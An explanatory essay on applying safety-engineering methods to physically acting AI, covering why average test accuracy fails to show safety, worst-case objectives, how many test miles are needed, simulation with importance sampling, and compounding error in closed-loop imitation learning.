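# Transferring safety-engineering methods from information systems to physically acting AI

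## What separates an information system from an AI that acts on the physical world?

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to attach a label such as "pedestrian" or "lamp post" to a picture. A photo archive can use one to sort its collection. A carmaker can connect the same program to a windscreen camera and use its labels to determine when the car brakes. If the classifier mislabels a pedestrian as a lamp post in the archive, someone searching for that picture won't find it until the label is corrected. If it makes the same mistake on the road, the car may not brake, and correcting the label afterwards can't undo a collision.

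The archive is an information system, meaning software that stores, combines and reports data. Its outputs are records, scores, rankings or recommendations. The car is an example of physical AI, meaning AI whose outputs drive motors, brakes, pumps or tools. Engineers who build information systems with machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data rather than from programmer-written rules) usually judge them by average performance, release new versions often and undo mistakes afterwards. Safety engineers, whose discipline developed around reactors, railways and aircraft, try to work out before release what could hurt someone. Physical AI needs both groups, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, described "minimal interaction" between them. The report gave the need to reconcile their methods, standards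 and cultures as its most important finding.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term only for complete systems that sense physical conditions, select an intervention, carry it out and use the result to adjust what they do next, so the classifier by itself does not qualify. Such a system need not look like a robot. One of the monograph's examples is a learned controller for the magnets that shape the plasma in a fusion experiment. Koopman, in *Embodied AI Safety*, uses "embodied AI" as another name for physical AI and gives robotaxis, smart medical devices and household robots as examples. The Shanghai group distinguishes the two terms, partly because researchers also study embodied agents in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. "Cyber-physical system" is an older and broader term for anything that couples computation to physical processes, including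 machines that follow fixed control rules without learning.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that the same perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once it is connected to actuators, the parts through which software moves things. So measuring a car's classifier more carefully cannot settle whether the car is safe. That also depends on what the car does with a wrong label: whether radar also covers the same stretch of road, how fast the car is going, and how late it can brake and still stop in time.

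### Harm, hazard, risk and what nobody knows

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016, revised 2017) proposes a definition of safety for machine learning that isn't tied to one application. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold, so a broken leg counts but a misplaced advertisement does not. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when missing knowledge leaves those probabilities unknown or only partly known. The paper defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

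A car manufacturer with decades of workshop records can estimate how often a brake hose leaks. It has no such records for how often its classifier will encounter a person carrying a large mirror across the street, and perhaps nobody in the company has thought of the question. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish between the two cases. That seems right for engineering purposes, because any probability assigned to the mirror would reflect the beliefs of the person who chose it more than conditions on the road. Some decision theorists would treat both cases the same way, because they hold that probability can express all uncertainty.

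A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under certain conditions in its environment. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, has the engineer assume the worst case for those conditions. *Safety*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot harms no one if the pavement is empty, but engineers still work on the hazard because they can control the robot's speed but not who steps out of a doorway. This work cannot reduce the risk to zero, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use.

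Safety is different from reliability, though people often confuse them. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs and software both met their requirements. The leg sensors produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded during descent, which was normal for them. The software was required to treat such signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines, and according to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), it did so while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

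Reliability and safety can conflict. *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a pressure tank for flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A thinner tank with a relief valve may protect people better. Similarly, raising a classifier's accuracy makes mistakes rarer but does nothing to limit the consequences of those that remain. Failure is also harder to define for learned software, because a failure means not meeting a requirement, and nobody has written down the right label for every picture a car's camera might take.

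### Data products, decision sciences and cyber-physical systems

Varshney and Alemzadeh sort the uses of machine learning into three groups. Data products automate informational services such as advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering. In the decision sciences, algorithms help people make important choices, such as those about parole, medical treatment or loans. Cyber-physical systems include surgical robots, self-driving cars and the power grid. The groups differ in at least four ways that affect the choice of method.

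| | Data products | Decision sciences | Cyber-physical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Usually a nuisance | Can be grave for the person concerned | Injury or death |
| Time to step in | Correction can wait | Usually enough for someone to look at the case | Sometimes milliseconds |
| Number of predictions | Millions or billions | Often few | Many, but few in any one dangerous situation |
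| Room for experiment | Large trials on live users | Mostly past records | Simulators and test tracks before the public road |

Varshney and Alemzadeh think data products seldom need special safety measures because mistakes do little harm and developers face little epistemic uncertainty. Developers can train models on billions of data points, so few inputs are wholly new. They can run large A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results, so the evidence comes from the real setting. They can also average over millions or billions of clicks, which makes the measured average close to the true one.

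Testing an information system on its users is acceptable only when mistakes do little harm. A company can show a worse ranking to a million people to find out that it is worse, but no one would let it test a worse braking rule that way. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that applications with more harmful mistakes also tend to be more uncertain. They are generalising from a handful of examples, but there is good reason to expect the pattern, because danger rules out the easiest way to learn, which is to try a change on users and measure the result.

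They list the small number of predictions as one source of uncertainty outside data products, which fits a loan office better than a fleet of cars. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so a fleet soon makes about as many predictions as a website. But a thousand successive pictures of an empty motorway carry hardly more information than one, and moments when somebody could get hurt remain rare.

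Some systems are hard to place in either group. A program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist and one that suggests a dose of radiation to a physician both produce only information. Whether either can injure a patient depends on the doctor. The program is an adviser if she has the time and the independent grounds to disagree with it. But if she signs whatever appears on the screen, its output works much like a command to a machine. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, therefore ask whether the person involved will notice an unwanted effect and can stop it in time, and put little weight on that person's mere presence.

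A credit model does not act physically, but its decisions can still change a person's life. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving loans for solar panels to poor households in rural India. Including the applicant's surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made treatment less fair, because surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. The lender, the applicant and society would each weigh the consequences of the same decision differently. Unlike a surgical cut, though, a loan refusal can be reversed later.

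Sources disagree about whether slower harms are safety issues. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count showing someone advertisements for worse-paid jobs as a safety issue, because any resulting harm is delayed and hypothetical. *Safety* takes the wider view that developers of ordinary software should also consider, for example, what a machine-curated social media feed may do to mental health. On this view, the case for leaving data products alone is strongest for immediate, physical harms and weaker for slower ones, because an average over clicks does not measure mental health.

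### What the usual methods take for granted

Developers of information systems rely on five methods whose assumptions are usually close to true for a website or a database.

The average test score comes first in most projects. Developers run the model on labelled examples they have set aside and report how often it was right. They assume that these examples resemble the cases the system will handle later, and that successes in some cases make up for mistakes in others.

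Data-quality management keeps records accurate, complete, current and consistently labelled. Kroll and Berzins list the questions involved: what information to gather and with which sensors, how to define the categories, what to do when values are missing, and how soon the data go out of date. The method assumes that good records already contain the desired behaviour. That is plausible in what Kroll and Berzins call a closed world, such as a door system that must recognise the known staff of a building. In an open world there is no limit on what may turn up, so a classifier with a fixed number of categories will eventually encounter an object that belongs to none of them.

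In human review, software passes doubtful cases to a person. In a project on predicting which IBM employees would resign, Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data; the team sent such rare cases to manual inspection. This works only if the software can identify its own doubtful cases and the decision can wait, and neither is certain. Developers commonly treat an input as doubtful when it lies near the boundary between two categories, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that distance from the boundary means little in regions with no training data. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, they see room only for something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operations in a reasonable manner.

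Fast release with rollback means putting out a new version, watching what happens and restoring the old version if something goes wrong. It assumes that restoring the software also restores the situation. *Physical AI* identifies resetting as a basic difference between simulated and physical work, because a simulator can restart from a saved state, while physical systems in general have no exact and inexpensive reset. A spilled chemical or a contaminated sample, for example, may be impossible to restore.

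Kroll and Berzins describe how the operators of an e-mail service monitor the total volume of mail delivered and the total amount of harmful mail blocked. When these figures worsen, the operators adjust a filter or block a sending server, and they can remove fraudulent messages from inboxes after delivery. This approach relies on harm arriving in many small pieces, so that it shows up in the totals while the operators can still act. By contrast, a single fatal crash barely changes the average for a fleet of self-driving cars, and any correction comes too late for the person killed.

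Safety engineers bring methods of their own, which are older and assume something quite different.

- Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous states and their causes, either forwards from a possible fault or backwards from an accident.
- Integrity levels grade how much rigour a function needs, from level 1, which might suit traffic lights, to level 4 for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft.
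- Redundancy gives the same job to more than one component, for instance radar and laser sensors beside a camera.
- Verification compares the behaviour of the finished system with its specification.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Traditionally, these methods assume that someone has specified in advance what the system should do. Kroll and Berzins explain that with machine learning, the specification is only implicit in the choice of data and training objective. They ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Another problem is that older forms of hazard analysis treat a system as separable parts that break at random, an approach Leveson and Thomas trace to the time before software. The National Academies conclude that existing safeguards for conventional software are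 generally incompatible with techniques that do not start from a specification. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

The Academies describe an error rate of 5 percent as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Current standards and validation techniques allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹, about fifty million times lower. The comparison is rough, because mislabelling a single picture differs from the failure of a subsystem, and many wrong labels cause no harm. But the gap is so large that the Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and they want designers to plan for substantial uncertainty in what a machine perceives.

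Developers of learned software therefore have to ask what happens after a mistake, and *Safety* advises them to treat every model as an unreliable component and build protection around it. Safety engineers have to work without a complete specification of the learned part. Kroll and Berzins suggest specifying limits on behaviour and arguing that anything the model does within those limits is safe. They add that this argument still rests on assumptions about the world that are difficult to validate and may not stay true.

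## Why does a good average not show that a physical system is safe?

Developers train most learned software by empirical risk minimisation. They choose a way to score mistakes, and a training program adjusts the model until its average score on a set of examples is as low as the program can get it. Afterwards they judge the model by the same kind of average on examples they held back. What they would like to make small is the expected loss, which Varshney and Alemzadeh define as

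$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]=\iint g(x,y)\,L(h(x),y)\,dx\,dy$$

$X$ stands for the input, such as a camera picture, and $Y$ for the right answer. The model $h$ gives the answer $h(x)$ to a picture $x$. The loss function $L$ scores the model's answer against the right one, for instance with 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The density $g(x,y)$ describes how often the picture $x$ and the right answer $y$ occur together in the world. The integrals weight each possible loss by how often it occurs and add up the results. With a loss of 0 or 1, the expected loss is the long-run share of mistakes.

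Nobody knows $g$ for a city street. Developers therefore collect $m$ labelled examples, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_m,y_m)$, and minimise the average loss over those:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{L(h(x_1),y_1)+L(h(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}$$

Machine-learning researchers call this average the "empirical risk" and the expected loss simply "risk", though neither necessarily measures harm to people. If the held-back examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use, their average loss approaches the expected loss as $m$ grows, by the law of large numbers.

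Suppose a carmaker tests a classifier on a million pictures. A hundred of them show a child running into the road, and the classifier misses the child in half of those. The 50 misses lower its overall accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, for example from 99 percent to 98.995 percent, a difference most people would round away. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would prefer one that missed all 100 children if it labelled 51 more lamp posts correctly.

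### Where the average goes wrong

The arithmetic in the illustration is correct, and the test set may be a fair sample of the road, but a loss of 0 or 1 does not measure injury. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe the usual loss as an abstract distance between the predicted and the true value. They point out that how much a mistake harms people can also depend on the input $x$, so the same mistake may be harmless in one situation and a safety issue in another. For example, a system that misses a pedestrian 200 metres away has plenty of time to detect her in a later picture, but it doesn't have that time if she is ten metres away.

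Another problem arises when the examples come from a different distribution than the one the system meets in use. Statisticians can correct for some of these shifts by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new conditions, but this requires some knowledge of those conditions, which Varshney and Alemzadeh note may be unavailable. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions easily outperformed it. The drone's lap times accurately measured its skill on the original track but gave almost no indication of how it would perform on the new one.

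Kroll and Berzins go further and argue that performance in real use is necessarily lower than laboratory estimates, because any data set covers only part of the world. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a car tested in snow may do better in sunshine. But laboratory estimates are usually too high, because developers tune their models to the data they have.

Even a sample from the right distribution misses some situations. If a situation occurs once in ten million pictures, about nine out of ten test sets of a million pictures will not contain it. The model's behavior in that situation depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some patterns over others that comes with the type of model. The average loss on those test sets is the same whether the model would brake or accelerate in that situation.

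The last difficulty is that a system may be used too few times for its average loss to come close to the expected loss, even if the expected loss is known exactly and measures the right thing. The law of large numbers concerns many repetitions, but a hospital may use a surgical robot only a few hundred times, and each patient bears only the outcome of her own operation. Suppose the robot injures one patient in a thousand, and the hospital performs 200 operations. The chance of at least one injury is about 18 percent, and if one happens, the hospital's injury rate is at least five times the expected rate. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that when a system makes few predictions, the loss it causes in operation can be much larger than its expected loss, even if no better model exists.

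### Objectives that look past the average

Structural engineers seldom design for the average load. A crane cable that breaks at ten tonnes and normally carries two has a safety factor of five (the ratio of the loads) and a safety margin of eight tonnes (the difference). Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a counterpart for learned models. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developers are unsure about, such as the weather or the mix of road users, let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected loss of the model under $\theta$, and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the loss of the best model that anyone could have built had they known $\theta$ in advance. The developers then choose the model that minimises one of these:

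$$\max_{\theta}\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

The difference, called regret, corresponds to the margin, and the ratio corresponds to the safety factor. The invented figures below show the share of pedestrians that two models miss when 95 percent of driving is in clear weather.

| | Clear | Fog | Average | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
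|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 14 points | 3.3 |
| Model B | 2% | 8% | 2.3% | 2 points | 2 |
| Best possible | 1% | 6% | | | |

Model A has the better average because fog is rare, while model B does better on both worst-case objectives. But both objectives compare a model with the best one available, which may still be dangerous. Even a model with no regret would miss 6 percent of pedestrians in fog, so it might be sensible to keep the car off foggy roads. The maximum also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include in $\theta$. The analogy with cables is also weaker than it looks. A cable that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a classifier that recognises a child in thick fog might miss one in light rain, because the conditions it faces don't fall on a single scale of difficulty.

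Developers can also set limits for named subgroups of people or situations, such as a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent for children in the road. That would have exposed the classifier in the illustration at once. For fairness between groups, Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow the four-fifths rule from the study of discrimination, which in terms of expected loss per person becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L\mid\text{protected group}]}{\mathbb{E}[L\mid\text{everyone else}]}\le\frac{5}{4}$$

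Their own formula divides one group's total loss by the other's without adjusting for group size. Read literally, it would let members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population suffer more than a hundred times as much harm per person as members of the other group. Even with the ratio corrected, a car that is equally dangerous to everyone would pass. For physical systems, an absolute limit on harm to each group is therefore more useful than a relative one.

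To weight mistakes by severity, developers multiply the loss from each one by a weight $c(x,y)$ that depends on the situation, and minimise $\mathbb{E}[c(X,Y)\,L(h(X),Y)]$. If an ordinary mistake in the illustration has a weight of 1 and missing a running child has a weight of 10,000, the 50 missed children make up about 98 percent of the weighted total, compared with half a percent of the mistakes before weighting. But someone has to justify the figure of 10,000, and Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a typical cyber-physical system, let alone ask people to put a weight on each. The result also depends on a handful of pictures, since ten fewer missed children would cut the total by a fifth. If the test set contains no running children, the total leaves out that danger whatever the weight.

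### How many miles would be enough?

All of these objectives still need evidence about rare events, so it matters how much evidence testing can supply. Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability $p$ of a death, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

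$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. If no events occur in $n$ trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the event's probability is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule applies to pictures as well as miles. If the classifier had found all 100 children, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 3 percent. To show a miss rate below 0.1 percent, a developer needs about 3,000 such pictures without a miss.

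The 95 percent means that a car with a death rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing a record this clean. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the car's death rate lies below the bound.

In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in their 2016 RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety*, using the exact formula $n=\ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$, where $n$ is the number of miles, $C$ is the confidence level and $R$ is the probability of driving a mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

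The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it requires that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would drive that far without a death only one time in twenty, and a fleet ten times as safe would do so about three times in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive if deaths do occur. Estimating its death rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, it must drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. If it is only 5 percent safer, an 80 percent chance requires 215 billion miles.

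| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event, to bound the rate at the human level | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To detect a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures for injuries and crashes are attainable, and robotaxi fleets have since built up long crash records. But records from carrying the public only become available after the decision to release the system, and a low rate of minor crashes doesn't establish a low rate of deaths.

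Aviation sets a harder target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 2,700 times the failure rate in the paper's example, which is why road tests for deaths would take only decades or centuries.

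Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly debugging lowers the failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after one correction to below 0.08 percent after six. If the trend continued, 23 corrections would reach the target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testing could measure each version's failure rate but could not establish that the failures are independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence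 predicts. There is at least as much reason to expect neural networks trained on the same road pictures to fail on the same inputs.

Butler and Finelli treat the software as a black box, so their arithmetic is the same whether a programmer wrote it or a training program produced it. They saw only two options, which were to accept a weaker requirement or to give up on demonstrating the original one by experiment. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, from the same year, similarly argues that the dependability demanded of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

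### Making rare events less rare

Butler and Finelli show that testing faster than real time saves much time only when inputs arrive far more slowly than a computer can test them. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save. Someone also has to judge whether each output was right, which may take longer than producing it.

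Driving simulators avoid some of this, since many can run at once and a program can detect a collision. But most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pair of tests that an outside body could run without access to the car's software. In one, which resembles a driving-licence examination, examiners put the car through set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of danger and record whether it crashes. This test shows whether the car has basic skills, but it can't produce a crash rate, because the examiners, rather than real traffic, determine how often each situation comes up.

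Their other test is meant to measure the crash rate, and it uses importance sampling: the simulator makes dangerous behaviour by other road users much more frequent than it is in life, and the testers correct for this afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a traffic episode $x$ in ordinary traffic, $Q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator, and $A(x)$ equal to 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

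$$\text{crash rate}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where the $n$ episodes come from the altered simulator. Suppose, for illustration, that a violent cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and the simulator produces one on every tenth trip. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips contain 100 cut-ins and 5 crashes, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per trip. Without the trick, testers would expect to wait two million trips for a single crash of this kind.

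The saving applies only to dangers that the testers have made more frequent. In the same 1,000 trips, 900 were ordinary. If none of those ended in a crash, then by the rule of three the crash rate on ordinary trips could still be as high as one in 300. This matters because, according to a finding cited by Liu and colleagues, over 90 percent of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their simulator makes dangerous events more frequent throughout a stretch of traffic, so it should cover much more than one kind of cut-in, but it can't speed up the discovery of failures unrelated to the behaviour of other vehicles.

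Subset simulation is another way to estimate small probabilities. Testers break a crash into stages, such as the car coming within two seconds of another, then within half a second, then colliding. If one run in a hundred reaches the first stage, and one in a hundred continues from each stage to the next, the crash probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A few thousand runs per stage are enough to estimate each factor. Some researchers instead fit a curve to near misses and extend it to collisions. This assumes that collisions lie on the same curve, and Butler and Finelli's debugging example shows how far beyond the data the curve may have to extend.

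When Liu and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean with respect to $P$, the traffic in their simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate, and running more episodes makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing crash simulations represent people's behavior, vehicle movement and the frequency of situations. To address them, it retrieves records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users, from the moment a driver forms an intention until the collision. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, but crash records are also scarce, and the people in them were mostly reacting to human drivers.

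*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) attempts to quantify the mismatch between a simulator and the real machine. For every state of the machine and every command it might receive, the method computes a bound on the gap between the simulator's average response and the real one. The bound holds with a stated probability, and sampling the states more densely tightens it. It could support a claim about how a robot arm or a car responds to its brakes, but not about how often a child runs out between parked cars.

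Researchers often don't show that their test results reflect the real world. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review of test methods, found studies that report failure rates without any statistical evidence of this. A failure rate from a test that searches for crashes is useful for fixing the software. But it is almost no use for estimating how often the car will crash, unless the testers know how much more frequent each situation was in the search than in real driving.

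### Counting evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, but engineers know something about its design before it leaves the factory. Bayesian methods let them express that knowledge as a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and update it with the results of test driving. However, a prior chosen for convenience may bring in unjustified assumptions, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

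Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the engineers for only one main judgement: how confident are they, before road testing, that the car meets its design goal? The method then considers every prior compatible with that judgement and uses the least favourable one. In their example, the goal $\varepsilon$ is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to support is that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate $p$. Let $q$ be the prior confidence in the goal. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt, $1-q$, sits just above $p$, because a car barely worse than people is the hardest bad car to detect. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the car is acceptable is

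$$\frac{q\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{q\,e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-q)\,e^{-pn}}$$

If we set this to 95 percent and solve for $n$, we get 69 million miles when $q$ is 90 percent and 476 million when $q$ is 10 percent. So good prior evidence can reduce the 275 million miles to a quarter, and weak evidence can increase them. The two kinds of 95 percent mean different things, but companies and regulators might base the same decision on either.

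The argument now depends on what justifies the 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by older methods. For a car without such a backup, it is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The advantage also disappears when people die. After 43 deaths, the conservative method with the same strong prior requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which Kalra and Paddock's approach requires 5 billion. However far the car drives without a death, the method never supports a claim stronger than the original design goal.

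The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues examined what happens if version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then replaces it with version B. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed, because B has no direct evidence that it meets the design goal, only the comparison with A. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. A developer who retrains a model every few weeks can therefore lose evidence faster than the fleet can collect it.

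### Proving a bound on the risk that remains

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, try to combine these approaches. They think a proof that a self-driving car is safe in every possible situation is out of reach, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They propose to prove instead that the failure rate stays below a threshold:

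$$\mathbb{E}_{P(s)}[f(s)]<\tau$$

Here $s$ is a scenario, $P(s)$ is the distribution of scenarios in the real environment, $f(s)$ is 1 if the system fails in $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For aircraft, for example, the threshold is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The proposal has engineers divide the scenarios in two. For a region in which formal methods can cope, such as traffic in which everybody obeys the rules, they prove mathematically that no failure occurs. Outside it they sample scenarios, run tests and add an allowance for everything that could make the result too low:

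$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(s_i)+\Delta_f+\Delta_E+\Delta_P<\tau$$

The sum is the failure rate in the tests, where $\hat f(s_i)$ records whether the system failed in test scenario $s_i$. $\Delta_f$ allows for the system behaving differently in the simulator than on the road. $\Delta_E$ is the sampling error from running only $n$ scenarios, which importance sampling can reduce. $\Delta_P$ allows for scenarios being more or less common in the world than in the model of it.

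A "provable" guarantee here is still probabilistic. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains that such guarantees involve two probabilities, one for how often the system may fail and another for the chance that the random sample was misleading. The rule of three includes both, with 3/$n$ as the failure rate and 95 percent as the confidence. Sampling theory can supply both numbers for $\Delta_E$, but for $\Delta_P$ it can do so only with independent data on how often each scenario occurs.

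That makes $\Delta_P$ the hardest of the three to control. Suppose the threshold is one failure in ten million trips, and the traffic model leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million trips and always makes the car fail. That omission alone adds ten times the permitted failure rate. To show that $\Delta_P$ is below the threshold, engineers would have to know the frequency of rare situations about as precisely as they want to know the frequency of failures, which is close to the original problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this error needs more research, and their paper is a roadmap with no finished proof for any car or robot. Its practical value for now is that developers who follow it have to state each allowance separately, whereas a company that reports only its simulator's failure rate in effect sets all three to zero.

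He and colleagues also want the threshold to fall over time, as systems learn from the rare failures found in testing. But each round of learning changes $f$, so the earlier tests were run on a different system, and engineers have to argue, as with versions A and B, that the new one is no worse. $P(s)$ may also change, because other drivers respond to how the car behaves.

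## What changes when a system's output alters its next input?

When a learned model uses a camera to keep a car in its lane, each steering angle it chooses moves the car and so changes the next picture, even on an empty road. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the system's action changes the situation it senses next. A classifier that sorts a photo archive isn't in such a loop, because a wrong label doesn't affect which picture comes next.

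Suppose also that the model learned from recordings of careful drivers, who rarely strayed more than 30 centimetres from the middle of the lane. The model steers slightly too far left, and the car drifts half a metre. The camera now shows the lane from a position that is rare in the recordings, so the next steering angle is more likely to be wrong too. That may take the car further left, to positions no recording contains. A test on held-back recordings would have measured the model's error rate correctly, but only for the middle of the lane. In the formula for the expected loss, the density $g$ now depends on the model $h$, so pictures collected before the model drives can't be a fair sample of the pictures it will receive.

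### How errors compound

Training a model to copy an expert's actions goes by the name of imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how badly it can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model acts differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving leads to. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps

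$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the model drives and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected total cost when the expert does.

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one mistake can lead to more. The chance of a first mistake at any one step is at most about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the car never gets back to familiar situations, so a mistake at the first step makes all $T$ steps wrong, a mistake at the second makes $T-1$ wrong, and so on. These add up to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which grows as fast as the bound. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1. A model that steers five times a second makes those 100 decisions in 20 seconds. After 1,000 decisions, a little over three minutes, the bound no longer rules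 out a drive that is wrong from start to finish.

Real systems can do much better than this if they recover easily. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that if the model's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. On a wide, straight road, an expert might need five steps to bring the car back, which makes the bound 0.5 in the example. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

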